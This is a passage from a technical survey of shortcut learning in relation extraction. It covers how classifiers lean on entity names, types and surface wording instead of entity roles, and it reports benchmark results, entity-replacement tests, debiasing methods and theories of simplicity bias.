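| Re-TACRED | 42.8 | 65.8 | 56.2 | 90.5 |
| RadGraph (radiology reports) | 1.7 | 92.8 | 74.2 | 93.8 |

On RadGraph, a model given only the entity names scores within a point of one given the full input, while the text with the entities unmarked is almost no help. The reports contain 29 entities on average, so the text alone doesn't indicate which pair to classify. The pattern reverses on the drug data, where both entities are always drugs or groups of drugs, and their names reveal little about whether a sentence describes an interaction.

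On five of the six datasets, models do better with entity names alone than with unmarked text, but this comparison puts the wording at a disadvantage, because text without markers doesn't show which two entities the model should relate. The blanked sentences of Peng and colleagues still show where the two entities are, and on TACRED models do better with these sentences than with names alone.

### What a name reveals

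An entity's name reveals its type. BERT does as well on TACRED when types replace the names, and the two versions share 95.7% of their correct answers. Peng and colleagues conclude that most of the information the classifier gets from a name is the entity's type.

Yet models given only the names score 19 points higher than models given only the types, so names must carry additional information. Part of the advantage comes from associations memorized in training. In the TACRED training data, "Washington" occurs only with the label for a state of residence, and BERT gave that label to a sentence in which a woman "was born in Washington state". It didn't make this mistake when types replaced the names. Repetition makes such associations easy to learn. In *How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?*, Wang, Hooi and colleagues (2023) counted only 420 different subject names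 in TACRED's 15,509 test examples, and "ShopperTrak" alone is the subject of 270.

The two names can also be informative together. "Ruben" and "Ruben van Assouw" probably refer to the same boy, but a classifier that sees only two person types can't infer this. The same cue misleads when the sentence doesn't relate the two names. Wang and colleagues took a sentence about a loan agreement, in which the marked pair has no relation, and replaced the pair with "American Association of University Women" and "Willingboro Chapter". The classifier then labelled one as a member of the other.

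### Lincoln kills Booth

Researchers can test whether a system recalls a relation or reads it from the sentence by making the sentence contradict the remembered fact. Taillé, Guigue and colleagues (2021) did this in *Separating Retention from Extraction in the Evaluation of End-to-end Relation Extraction*, using systems that must find both the entities and the relations in a bare sentence.

They first measured the overlap between training and test data, and found that 23% of the test triples in CoNLL04, a small collection of news sentences, also occur in the training data. The systems scored an F1 of 90 to 93 on these triples, but only 54 to 65 on triples in which neither argument had appeared in the same role during training. A program that only looks up training triples scores 90.9 on the repeated ones. The gap doesn't prove that the systems recall the facts, because familiar names may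 also be easier to find.

Taillé and colleagues then swapped the two names in the sentence. "John Wilkes Booth, who assassinated President Lincoln, was an actor" became "President Lincoln, who assassinated John Wilkes Booth, was an actor". The correct triple is now (President Lincoln, Kill, John Wilkes Booth). A system that follows the wording extracts this triple, even if it would fail when the markers change places. A system that relies on memory still predicts that Booth killed Lincoln.

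The test uses the two CoNLL04 relations whose arguments share a type, and only sentences that state the relation once. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each system extracted the stated triple before and after the exchange, and the percentage in which it still extracted the old triple afterwards. A system can extract both triples, so the two percentages after the exchange can add up to more than 100.

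| System | Kill: before | Kill: after | Kill: old triple | Located in: before | Located in: after | Located in: old triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpERT | 84.4 | 37.3 | 61.3 | 73.0 | 19.5 | 26.5 |
| SpERT without its vector for the words in between | 87.6 | 40.0 | 65.8 | 76.2 | 25.4 | 21.1 |
| TABTO | 90.7 | 28.4 | 61.3 | 78.9 | 29.7 | 28.6 |
| PURE | 81.3 | 44.0 | 12.0 | 74.6 | 49.7 | 4.3 |

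For killings, three of the four systems extracted the old triple more often than the new one. PURE extracted the old triple in only 12% of cases. It first finds the entities and their types, then passes the sentence to a separate relation classifier, whereas SpERT and TABTO use shared vectors for both steps. Taillé and colleagues think that access to the types makes PURE depend less on the particular names. But PURE still found the new triple in only 44% of cases, against 28% to 40% for the others, and much of its advantage on killings comes from extracting neither triple, which it did in at least another 44%. Given a sentence in which Kennedy fires at Lee Harvey Oswald's motorcade, all four systems, including PURE, extracted that Oswald killed Kennedy.

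The figures for locations are harder to interpret. Swapping the names in "Milan, Italy" produces a text that places Italy in Milan, and a system that rejects this may be using what it has learned about cities and countries rather than a remembered triple. All the systems also build on BERT, which could have learned about Lincoln and Booth in pre-training. Taillé and colleagues do not rule out that source of memory, and acknowledge that two relations from one dataset are a narrow basis for conclusions.

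### Five ways to replace a name

A less extreme test replaces the names in a sentence but keeps its relation label. If "Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa" becomes "Barack Obama painted the Mona Lisa", the sentence is false but still expresses the same relation between creator and work. Results from such tests vary widely, even for the same model on the same dataset. The table shows F1 scores on TACRED for LUKE, which was pre-trained on entities as well as words.

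| Source | How the new names were chosen | Original | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolano and colleagues | at random, from the same role in the same relation | 72.0 | 64.9 |
| Mensah and colleagues | from Wikipedia, same type | 71.1 | 63.8 |
| Nolano and colleagues | at random, same type but from another relation | 72.0 | 57.3 |
| Wang and colleagues | up to 200 random tries, same type | 72.7 | 45.0 |
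| He and colleagues | same type, selected to give little away | 70.8 | 44.4 |

The 45.0 is close to a worst case. Wang and colleagues replace the names in every example the classifier gets right, test it again, and repeat this up to 200 times on the examples it still gets right. Suppose each replacement had just a 1 in 500 chance of turning a correct answer wrong, independently of the others. After 200 rounds, about a third of the initially correct answers would have failed (1 − (499/500)²⁰⁰). The result shows that misleading names exist for many sentences, but it doesn't measure how well the classifier would do on the next unfamiliar name. The milder 63.8 comes from Mensah, Kochkina and colleagues (2025), in *A Variational Approach for Mitigating Entity Bias in Relation Extraction*.

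In *Rethinking Relation Extraction*, He, Chu and colleagues (2025) also select the replacement names for their benchmark, DREB. They train a network to predict the relation from the two names and prefer replacements that show little of this bias. To avoid unnatural text, they generate several candidate sentences and keep the one with the lowest perplexity under the language model GPT-2. LUKE falls from 88.9 to 39.4 on the Re-TACRED version, a larger drop than on TACRED, so Re-TACRED's cleaner labels evidently don't protect a classifier from relying on names.

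Nolano, Blum and colleagues (2024), in *Pointing out the Shortcomings of Relation Extraction Models with Semantically Motivated Adversarials*, tested seven classifiers on sentences whose entity names had been replaced in different ways. The average F1 was 68.0 on the ordinary test set. When both names were replaced, it fell to 48.1 with names from the same role, 39.2 with other names of the same type, 16.0 with names of a different type ("Stratolaunch painted the Berlin Wall") and 14.5 with masks. Across all the replacements, including those that changed only one name, F1 fell by an average of 48.5%.

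That average overstates the reliance on names. One classifier has explicit rules about which types fit which relation, so it fails by design when types are masked or changed. It scored 0.0 on every masked set, presumably because a mask has no type that satisfies a rule, and 4.8 when both types changed. The ordinary scores also cover all 15,509 test examples, whereas the replaced sets leave out 9,232 of them, mainly because an argument (often a pronoun) has no Wikidata entry. Some of the loss may therefore come from comparing different sentences. The fall from 48.1 to 39.2 is better evidence because both sets use the same sentences and types that fit the relation, and only the association between names and relation changes.

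Nolano and colleagues also argue that the classifiers don't use types, because at most about half of the classifiers' answers fit the types of the new pair. But their count appears to treat "no relation" as a misfit whenever some relation would suit the types, even though entities of any types can be unrelated. The sharp drop when the types change suggests that types matter a good deal.

### Whether classifiers need the evidence in a document

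Names have even more influence in longer texts. In DocRED, a dataset of Wikipedia passages, a relation can hold between entities in different sentences, and a system has to combine information from those sentences. For *Did the Models Understand Documents?*, Chen, Chen and Zhou (2023) had people mark every word they relied on to infer 7,342 relations in 699 of these passages. An annotator then checked that nobody could infer the relation with those words masked.

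Next they masked the words marked as evidence and ran six classifiers again. Between 79% and 89% of the relations originally predicted stayed the same. Reversing the evidence, by adding "not" or substituting an antonym, changed at most about 10% of predictions.

Changing the names had a far larger effect. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the names within each document, F1 fell from 61–67 to 14–23. When they substituted names that never occur in the training data, it fell below 9. When they gave classifiers trained on whole documents only the two names, F1 was still 53, about 85% of the original. Unlike the names-only scores on TACRED, this score comes from classifiers that had learned from the full text, so it is direct evidence of what they use.

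DocRED encourages classifiers to predict relations from entity names, because some of its labels were produced in the same way. Chen and colleagues note that its original annotators could label a pair such as Obama and the US as "president of" from general knowledge, whether or not the document supported the label.

### Types as legitimate evidence

Entity types can rule out some relations, so it would be odd to ask a classifier to ignore them altogether. In *An Improved Baseline for Sentence-level Relation Extraction*, Zhou and Chen (2022) also defend using entity names. They point out that many researchers try to improve relation extraction by adding knowledge about entities from databases, which would make no sense if classifiers ought to disregard who the entities are.

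Their own classifier writes each entity's type into the sentence next to its name. With RoBERTa, it reached an F1 of 74.6 on TACRED, against 71.4 with the same punctuation marks but no types. They also tested it on examples whose entities never occur in the training data, so that it couldn't recall a training triple. On these, BERT large scored 77.0 with names and types and 75.8 with types alone. The gap was wider on Re-TACRED, at 89.8 against 85.6. Names therefore help even when the entities are new to the model, perhaps because they indicate a finer type than "organisation" or "person".

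Some of the benefit of entity types is spurious. Adding them to the entity markers raised F1 by 3.1 to 3.9 points on the full TACRED test set, but by only 0.5 to 1.5 points on the test examples whose labels match those in Re-TACRED. Zhou and Chen suspect that some annotators chose a label from the two entities without reading the whole sentence. If so, a classifier that relies on types is scored as correct for taking the same shortcut.

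Types are also less reliable in use than in a benchmark, where people or a curated file supply them. Dai and colleagues corrupted the types at test time. With 10% of them wrong, a classifier of Zhou and Chen's design lost 8.7 points on the clinical notes, 9.1 on Re-TACRED and 6.3 on TACRED. On the drug data it lost nothing even with half of them wrong, and on SciERC only 1.2 points. Dai and colleagues explain the difference by how closely relations and types go together in each dataset, which they measure with pointwise mutual information:

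PMI(r, t) = log( n(r, t) × N / (n(r) × n(t)) ),

where N is the number of training examples, n(r) the number with relation r, n(t) the number with the pair of types t, and n(r, t) the number with both. Take 1,000 examples, of which 100 have the relation and 100 have the types. If 10 have both, as chance would predict, PMI is log 1 = 0. If 80 have both, it is log 8, and the types are a strong cue. The values cluster around zero for the drug data and SciERC and spread widely for the other four datasets, so the classifiers seem to lean on types where types pay. Even there, types can't settle who fills which role when both arguments have the same type.

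### Training a classifier to disregard names

Blanking out the names is the simplest remedy, and it is expensive. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, a version of Zhou and Chen's classifier that saw types but no names was unaffected by replacements (60.9 before, 61.3 after). With names, the classifier scored 74.6 on the ordinary test and 49.3 after the replacements. MixDebias, which He and colleagues propose together with DREB, keeps the names and changes the training instead:

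1. It collects the entities in the training data and sorts them by type.
2. For each training sentence it makes a copy with other names of the same types.
3. The classifier reads both versions and produces two lists of probabilities, P for the original and P′ for the copy. A penalty grows with the difference between them.
4. The classifier also reads the context without the names, which gives a third list, C. If it is sure of the right label with the names but not without them, the sentence counts for less in training.

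The penalty in step 3 uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one list of probabilities is from another:

KL(P‖P′) = Σ P(r) log( P(r) / P′(r) ).

MixDebias averages KL(P‖P′) and KL(P′‖P) because the two usually differ. Suppose there are only two labels, and the classifier gives "founded by" a probability of 0.9 with the original names and 0.5 with the new ones. The two divergences are 0.37 and 0.51, so the penalty is 0.44. It would be 0 if the probabilities were the same with both sets of names.

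For step 4, let j be the right label. The ordinary loss, −log P(j), is multiplied by the weight

1 − (P(j) − λC(j)),

where λ is a constant that worked best at 0.2. If P(j) is 0.9 and the context alone gives the right label 0.8, the weight is 0.26. If the context alone gives it 0.1, the weight is 0.12, and the sentence has less than half as much influence. The total loss is this weighted term plus β times the penalty, where β sets how much the agreement between the two versions matters.

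| Classifier and dataset | Ordinary test: before → after | DREB: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| LUKE, TACRED | 70.8 → 69.9 | 44.4 → 62.4 |
| LUKE, Re-TACRED | 88.9 → 88.0 | 39.4 → 77.7 |
| Zhou and Chen's, TACRED | 71.3 → 72.0 | 50.9 → 70.0 |
| Zhou and Chen's, Re-TACRED | 87.4 → 87.3 | 46.3 → 82.2 |

The gains are large, and scores on the ordinary test fall by at most a point. Training takes more computation because the classifier processes three versions of every sentence. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the replaced names. LUKE scores 62.1 on the TACRED version of DREB without step 4, but 45.8 without the penalty. A good result was to be expected, since the test changes sentences in the same way as the training does, although it draws its names from Wikidata.

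Mensah and colleagues instead mix each entity's vector with a random one, so that the model receives less information about the specific name. This raised LUKE's score from 63.8 to 66.5 on their TACRED sentences with replaced entities, and from 51.8 to 58.7 on biomedical abstracts. They concede that the method doesn't easily extend to large language models.

Neither method teaches a classifier anything about roles. In MixDebias, the copy has the same wording, entity types and marked positions as the original, so a classifier that always follows the event+type heuristic gives both versions the same answer and incurs no penalty. Discouraging the use of names could therefore push a classifier toward the wording. He and colleagues don't test for this, but CRE, the challenge set of Rosenman and colleagues, would be a natural way to do so.

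### Three ways to skip one step

The results on wording and the results on names are compatible if a classifier can use both cues. On an ordinary benchmark, the cues are largely redundant. On SemEval, Peng and colleagues got a micro-F1 of 87.1 from the full sentence, 79.8 with the two nouns blanked out and 67.7 from the nouns alone. For example, the nouns "bottle" and "honey" suggest the Content-Container relation, as does the phrase "full of". Either cue is usually enough, and the classifier can use either without working out which thing the sentence places inside the other.

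When the cues disagree, models don't always follow the same one. If the markers in a SemEval sentence are exchanged, the nouns still indicate the right answer, since the bottle is still the container. Yet the large EM-C classifier of Lyu and colleagues kept its original answer for 66% of the sentences it had first classified correctly, so in those cases it followed the wording or the order of mention rather than the nouns. In the CoNLL04 sentences about killings, predictions mostly followed the names. The data are a likely explanation for the difference, though they can't be the only one, because the two experiments used different systems. CoNLL04 mentions many famous people, and almost a quarter of its test triples also appear in its training data, whereas SemEval marks common nouns.

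How much the wording helps also depends on the amount of training data. With 1% of the TACRED training set, BERT scored 22.0 from names alone and 21.1 from the full sentence, so the wording added nothing. With 10%, it scored 43.3 from names alone and 57.9 from the full sentence.

Removing a cue has a similar effect to choosing different data, because the classifier falls back on the cues that remain. Replacing entity names with blanks leaves only the wording, while replacing them with types leaves both the wording and the types. CRE has a similar effect without masking anything. Edward and his parents all have the same entity type, and few classifiers will have seen the family in training, so most can use only the wording of the sentence, which mentions a birth.

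A high score after one cue is changed shows only that the model does not rely heavily on that cue. A test of whether models use entity roles would have to disable all the cues at once. It would need unfamiliar names of a single type, a sentence that relates only some of the named entities, and questions about each pair in both orders. Benchmarks that replace entity names, including DREB, supply the unfamiliar names but ask only about the original pair in its original order.

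## Why training rewards the shortcut, and how it transfers

Rosenman and colleagues trace the event+type heuristic mainly to the way people assemble training data. Written out in steps, their explanation runs as follows:

1. Training adjusts a network's weights only to lower its loss on the training examples.
2. Each training sentence appears with one marked pair, and therefore with one label.
3. So within the training data, the sentence alone determines the label.
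4. A large enough network can learn any assignment of labels to sentences.
5. So a network that ignores the markers can reach the lowest possible loss, and nothing in the loss pushes it to use them.

### Four sentences and one extra pair

An invented dataset of four examples meets these conditions:

| Sentence | e1 | e2 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann was born in 1950. | Ann | 1950 | date of birth |
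| Bob died in 1990. | Bob | 1990 | date of death |
| Carla married Dev. | Carla | Dev | spouse |
| Edward, the son of John, was born in 1561. | Edward | 1561 | date of birth |

A classifier that looks only for the words "born", "died" and "married" gets all four right, and its loss can fall arbitrarily close to zero.

Now add a fifth example, the last sentence again with John as e1, 1561 as e2 and the label "no relation". A rule that uses only the sentence has to give both versions the same probabilities. If it gives "date of birth" the probability p, "no relation" can get at most 1 − p, and the loss on the two examples together is at least

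−log p − log(1 − p).

This loss is lowest at p = ½, where it equals 2 log 2 (about 1.39), so the average loss over the five examples can't fall below about 0.28. The event+type heuristic does no better, because Edward and John are both people, but the role rule can still bring the loss to zero.

The extra pair determines which heuristics the sentence can expose. If it had been Edward and John, with the label "parents", the event heuristic would have failed but the event+type heuristic would not, because two people are a different combination of types from a person and a year. Even the pair of John and 1561 doesn't expose a classifier that always picks the first person named. Exposing that classifier requires sentences that name someone else before the person who was born.

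### How TACRED got its pairs

SemEval-2010 Task 8 fits the second step exactly because each sentence has one entity pair. TACRED comes close, since Rosenman and colleagues found more than one distinct label in only 3.46% of its sentences. If each of those sentences has two examples and every other sentence has one, a classifier that ignores the entity markers could still fit about 97% of the data. The remaining 3% is less than half the share of TACRED examples that Zhang and colleagues estimated were mislabelled.

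The selection of pairs strengthens the effect. Every pair in TACRED includes a person or organisation that the yearly evaluation had used as a query, and the pairs came from two sources. For 10,691 annotations, a system in the evaluation had already extracted the relation and a professional annotator had confirmed it, so crowd workers only had to find the sentence and the two entities. For the other 110,021, software paired a query entity with another mention, and crowd workers chose the label. Zhang and colleagues also limited the number of sentences for each query entity to

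N = min(9c, 300),

where c is the number of correct facts that the competing systems had found about it. An entity with 20 such facts got 180 sentences, and one with none got no sentences.

Up to about half of the 21,773 TACRED examples that state a relation may be there because somebody had already confirmed the relation. The requirement that each pair include a query entity also excludes some of the most useful negative examples. If Edward is a query entity and John isn't, (Edward, 1561) and (Edward, John) qualify, but (John, 1561) does not.

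The data contain a weak signal for telling whether a relation holds between the marked entities or between others, although Rosenman and colleagues conclude that they contain none. The five steps concern any function of the sentence, including one that memorises every sentence separately, while the event heuristic is much more limited. Suppose John is the query entity, and (John, 1561) is the sentence's only pair, labelled "no relation". The sentence has only one label, yet the event heuristic predicts the wrong one. The TACRED test errors that Alt and colleagues sorted by cause include such cases. How weak the signal is remains unclear without a count of such examples in the training data.

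In 2017, Zhang and colleagues expected TACRED's many negative examples to prevent false positives. They had some evidence for this, since their system's F1 at filling a knowledge base rose by about 10 points when they trained it on all the negative examples instead of 20% of them. But a negative example only helps against the event heuristic if its sentence mentions a relation between other entities. If the sentence mentions no relation, the heuristic and the role rule both label it correctly.

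### When two rules fit the same data

The argument so far shows only that a network can ignore the markers. The role rule also fits the four sentences, so explaining what classifiers do requires a further premise, that training tends to find the sentence-based rule when both rules fit.

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, tested a premise of this kind on text, though not on relations. They built 20 sentence classification tasks in which two rules fit the training data equally well. In one task, every training sentence in the positive class has a main verb in the "-ing" form and contains the word "the", and every training sentence in the negative class has neither. Checking for "the" only requires spotting a word, while checking the main verb requires some grammar, because "Cats who eat mice are purring" has a main verb in the "-ing" form and "Cats who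 are eating mice purr" does not.

Each test sentence has only one of the two features, so each answer shows which rule the classifier follows. The test sentences also come from different templates, so a classifier cannot succeed by recognising a familiar sentence pattern. The score is the correlation between the answers and the grammatical rule, which is 1 for a classifier that always follows that rule and −1 for one that always follows the surface rule.

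Warstadt and colleagues compared the public version of RoBERTa, which they estimate was pre-trained on about 30 billion words, with 12 versions they pre-trained on between 1 million and 1 billion words. In a control experiment with unambiguous training data, most of the networks learned each feature well, including the grammatical ones. When the training data was ambiguous, the 12 smaller-scale networks mostly followed the surface rule. Only the public version favoured grammar with some regularity, and it still often followed the surface rule. A network can therefore represent a grammatical feature without using it when a surface rule also fits the training data.

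The researchers then replaced a few training examples with ones that fit only the grammatical rule:

| Words of pre-training | Share of such examples at which the grammatical rule takes over |
|---|---|
| 1 million | not reached at 1% |
| 10 million and 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| about 30 billion | already mixed at 0% |

By this measure, the conflicting labels in TACRED should be more than enough to teach RoBERTa not to rely on the shortcut, but it still accepted about a third of the false pairs in CRE. Differences between the tasks could explain this. The labels in the experiment were clean, and each task had one simple grammatical feature, while TACRED has 41 relations. Many of TACRED's conflicting labels may also belong to pairs of different types, which are not evidence against the event+type heuristic.

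How much the networks relied on a surface cue also depended on the cue. They often relied on capitalisation but seldom on sentence length, so the premise that networks prefer surface cues is too simple.

### What makes a cue easy to learn

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a cue's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They generated artificial inputs from a core cue c and a shortcut cue s:

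x = a_c · c · w_c + a_s · s · w_s.

Here w_c and w_s are random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and a_c and a_s set how strongly each cue appears in the input. When both cues predicted the label 90% of the time, networks relied more on the stronger one. They also relied more on the shortcut when it was less predictive than the core cue but strong enough. The bias was clear, for example, when the shortcut was right 85% of the time and 64 times as strong as the core cue. The bias grew with the number of layers.

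Networks without a nonlinear step were almost unbiased. For a simplified two-layer nonlinear network, Hermann and colleagues derive that the cue with the larger product a · μ has more influence, where a is the cue's strength and μ measures how far apart the two classes lie on that cue. A cue that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of 1.04. By this formula, the less reliable cue has more influence if it is more than about 1.24 times as strong.

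These experiments used vectors and images. For language models, *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) summarises an earlier finding by Lovering and colleagues, who could predict a feature's influence from how easy it was to extract after pre-training and how much evidence the fine-tuning data contained for it. If this applies to relation classification, wording has an early advantage over the entity markers, because BERT was pre-trained on billions of words of text that included "born" and "caused", whereas the markers are new tokens that it starts learning only in fine-tuning. That would fit the poor result of the briefly trained EM-C base in the direction test.

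In an extreme case from 2020, Shah and colleagues joined pictures of handwritten digits to photographs, always a 0 with a car and a 1 with a truck, so that either half was enough to identify the class. According to *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), the trained networks' answers depended entirely on the digit and didn't change when the photograph was replaced. Larger networks and ensembles behaved the same way. Yet when the 2026 paper examined the dominant components of networks trained on this task, it found that they had also learned something from the photographs. As with RoBERTa and grammar, a network may learn a cue that doesn't affect its answers.

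One explanation is gradient starvation. With the usual loss of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct label, the gradient on that label's score has size 1 − p. Once an easy cue has raised p from 0.5 to 0.99, the gradient has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.01, leaving little to drive the learning of a slower cue. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) discusses both this effect and a competing explanation, the volume hypothesis, according to which simple solutions occupy far more of the space of possible weights than complex ones. Methods that don't use gradients also tend to find simple solutions, which supports the volume hypothesis.

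Li and colleagues trained a network on coloured digits whose colour matched the label 90% of the time, and tracked how it learned colour and digit class. Colour explained 25.4% of the variation in the inputs and digit class 16.6%, and the network learned colour first. Their theory predicts that training on all the data at once keeps strengthening the shortcut, while the randomness of small batches lets the network come to rely on the core feature, here the digit class. The theory assumes that separate parts of the network handle the two features. Their comparison of batch sizes supports it only weakly, since small batches raised accuracy just from 97.10% to 98.06%, on test data where colour still predicted the label. If batch size does matter, it further complicates Lyu and colleagues' comparison of large and base-size networks, because they trained the two with different batch sizes.

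### More sentences or more pairs

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to estimate when a learner should give up a shortcut. They treat learning as compression, in which an ideal learner chooses the rule with the smallest total cost in bits,

L + N × D.

L is the length of the rule's description, N is the number of training examples, and D is the average number of extra bits per example needed to correct the rule's predictions. When N is small, L makes up most of the total L + ND, so a short rule is favored. A longer rule with a lower D becomes favored once N is large enough.

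Suppose every sentence states one relation and the collectors always mark the pair it relates. D is then 0 for both the role rule and a rule based on the wording. If the wording rule is shorter, training selects it however large N becomes, so collecting more such sentences doesn't help.

Suppose that 1% of the examples come from sentences like Edward's, each used twice with fitting types and different labels. The wording rule loses one bit on each of these examples, so its D is 0.01. If the role rule takes 500 more bits to describe (an invented figure), it wins with more than 50,000 examples. If the share is 10%, the threshold drops to 5,000.

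Nobody can calculate these description lengths exactly for a real classifier. Marty and colleagues tested their theory on coloured digits, where it correctly predicted the order in which networks moved from one kind of cue to another. The theory also predicts that with enough data, a learner may abandon a reliable rule for a more complicated one that works only on the training sources. In relation extraction, memorising names would be a natural example of such a rule.

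Rosenman and colleagues recommend that test sets, and ideally training sets too, include every relevant pair in each sentence. Where that is impractical, they suggest annotating confusion sets, which means that when one pair in a sentence is labeled, all other pairs with the same entity types are labeled too. The CRE sentence about Edward names five entities (three people, a place and a year), which form 20 ordered pairs. The confusion set for Edward's date of birth contains only three of them, one for each person with the year 1561.

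The main objection to annotating additional pairs is that most are unrelated, so annotators would spend much of their time confirming that no relation exists. FREDA, the exhaustively annotated dataset of Strobl and colleagues, has about 21 false pairs for every true one. Treating every unmarked pair as negative, as they did, saves work, but any related pair the annotators overlook is then mislabeled.

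Even a modest number of extra pairs can help. The half of CRE that Rosenman and colleagues used for retraining was only 8% the size of TACRED's training set. Lyu and colleagues trained on exchanged markers, which requires no annotation but provides no examples of entities that the sentence leaves unrelated.

One can also change the training method and leave the data alone. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, first train a small network and treat the examples it gets wrong as the ones on which shortcuts fail. When they train the main network, they mix the vector of each ordinary example, z, with the vector z′ of one of these exceptions that has the same label:

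(1 − λ)z + λz′,

with λ drawn at random between 0 and 0.5. On three datasets of sentence pairs, this raised BERT's average accuracy on challenge data from 50.7% to 67.1%, while accuracy on the ordinary test data went from 87.8% to 87.4%. They didn't try relation extraction. The method also needs some exceptions to work with, and a dataset with one pair per sentence may contain few.

### From one dataset to another

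If classifiers learn patterns specific to one dataset, their scores should fall on another dataset with the same relations. Arzt and colleagues tested this with two general datasets, NYT (New York Times sentences with Freebase labels) and TACRED-RE (TACRED with Alt and colleagues' corrections). They used the six biographical relations the two share. A third dataset, Biographical, consists of Wikipedia sentences with partly automatic labels and shares four of these relations.

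They fine-tuned LLaMA 3.1 8B and the smaller encoder DeBERTa, once on each dataset, and also gave LLaMA prompts with five examples or none. The scores are macro-F1:

| Model | Training data or prompt | NYT | TACRED-RE | Biographical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | fine-tuned on NYT | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| LLaMA | fine-tuned on TACRED-RE | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| DeBERTa | fine-tuned on NYT | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
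| DeBERTa | fine-tuned on TACRED-RE | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| LLaMA | five NYT examples | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| LLaMA | five TACRED-RE examples | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| LLaMA | no examples | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.24 |

Fine-tuning on NYT produced the highest score on its own test set, but the result transferred worst. On TACRED-RE, LLaMA scored 0.45 after this training and 0.58 with no examples at all. (LLaMA 3.1 dates from 2024, so these scores are no guide to what current models can do.)

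Shortcuts are only one possible cause of such drops, because the datasets also define their labels differently. Before comparing the datasets, Arzt and colleagues merged TACRED-RE's separate labels for city, state or province, and country of birth to match NYT's single label for place of birth, so that difference can't explain the drop. Other differences remain, such as TACRED-RE's explicit "no relation" label. NYT's "None" is poorly defined and might mean either that the entities are unrelated or that their relation isn't on the list. TACRED-RE also labels a man who "was sent to Cuba as a spy" as having lived there, but the model trained on NYT answered "None".

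Wrong labels are probably a larger problem. Zhang and colleagues cite Riedel and colleagues' finding that up to 31% of labels can be wrong when they come from matching Freebase to news text. In one NYT sentence, Henryk Tomaszewski dies at home in Warsaw, but the label gives Warsaw as his birthplace.

The Biographical test helps to separate these causes because both versions of LLaMA were tested on the same sentences and labels. The version trained on TACRED-RE scored 0.69 and the version trained on NYT scored 0.30, so much of the trouble must come from the NYT training data. Arzt and colleagues rule out vocabulary as the main reason, since Biographical shares more words with NYT than with TACRED-RE. They blame the noisy labels, and the prompting results support this explanation. Prompting with five NYT examples led to better scores on both other datasets than fine-tuning on thousands, presumably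 because five examples are too few to pass on the labeling errors.

Label noise and shortcuts aren't entirely separate causes, though. Freebase labels depend on the entities' names, so part of the 0.87 on NYT may reflect a shortcut that the noise created.

There is less evidence that the event heuristic caused the drop. The heuristic would lead models to predict relations where there are none, but the models trained on NYT mostly made the opposite error, answering "None" too often. Arzt and colleagues found some errors that fit the heuristic but gave no count of them, so it is unclear how much of the drop it explains.

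They may also have blamed the datasets for some of the models' errors. They object that TACRED-RE allows only one relation per example, and cite a sentence in which Gross, "who is himself Jewish", is sent to Cuba. Its only label is place of residence, although the sentence also states his religion. But the religion relates Gross to "Jewish", not to Cuba, so a model that answers "religion" when Gross and Cuba are the marked pair has made the error that CRE was designed to expose.

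## Whether supplying grammar or role labels helps

Most of the remedies so far change a classifier's training examples. Another approach is to give the classifier a grammatical analysis of the sentence or labels for the entities' roles. This should help if classifiers neglect roles because roles are hard to extract from raw text, but it may not help if they neglect roles because the training data never require them.

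### The shortest path between two nouns

A dependency parse is a tree that links each word of a sentence to the word it depends on. Each link has a direction and a label, such as "subject" or "object". Xu and colleagues built a network on such parses in 2015. They use a SemEval sentence that begins "The singer, who performed three of the nominated songs, also caused a commotion", in which the marked nouns are "singer" and "commotion" and the relation is Cause-Effect.

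In this sentence, "singer" depends on "caused" as its subject, and "commotion" depends on "caused" as its object. The verb "performed" depends on "singer", and the words about the songs depend in turn on "performed". The shortest path between the two nouns is therefore

singer ← (subject) caused (object) → commotion.

The path omits the clause about the songs, and it also carries information about roles. From "singer", it goes up a subject link and down an object link, while from "commotion" it goes up an object link and down a subject link. The two orders of the pair therefore give different inputs even without entity markers. Passive sentences have different link labels, so a classifier could learn that their grammatical subject is the effect.

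Xu and colleagues assume that the shortest path between two nouns describes their relation. If both nouns belong to the same verb, the path passes through that verb. Otherwise it passes through a chain of verbs in which each shares a participant with the next.

The dependency path between two entities sometimes leaves out a word that matters. Zhang, Qi and Manning (2018), in *Graph Convolution over Pruned Dependency Trees Improves Relation Extraction*, give the example of an email which showed that a man "was not a relative of Mike Cane". The word "not" lies off the path, so the path alone suggests that the two men are related. A path can also include irrelevant words. Xu and colleagues (2016) parsed a sentence about valuables locked in "a safe or a closet", and the path to "safe" went through "closet".

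A path does not rule out the event heuristic either. In "Edward, the son of John, was born in 1561", the path from Edward to 1561 goes through "born", and the path from John to 1561 goes through "son", "Edward" and "born". A network can distinguish these paths, but one that relies only on the presence of "born" will still label 1561 as John's date of birth.

### Eight points for knowing the subject

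The 2015 network turns every word, link direction and link label on the path into a vector. It processes these in windows of three, keeps the largest value of each resulting feature, and passes those values to the output layer. Without extra lexical features, it reached an F1 of 81.9 on SemEval, lower than the 84.1 of dos Santos and colleagues' network, which used no parse.

Xu and colleagues also measured how much it matters to know which noun is the relation's subject, meaning the one that fills the first role in its name, such as the cause. When they hid this assignment, the path always ran from e1 to e2. When they gave it, the path ran from subject to object. They tested on 2,182 sentences held out from the training data:

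| Assignment in training | Assignment in testing | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| hidden | hidden | 79.3 |
| given | hidden | 81.3 |
| given | given | 89.2 |

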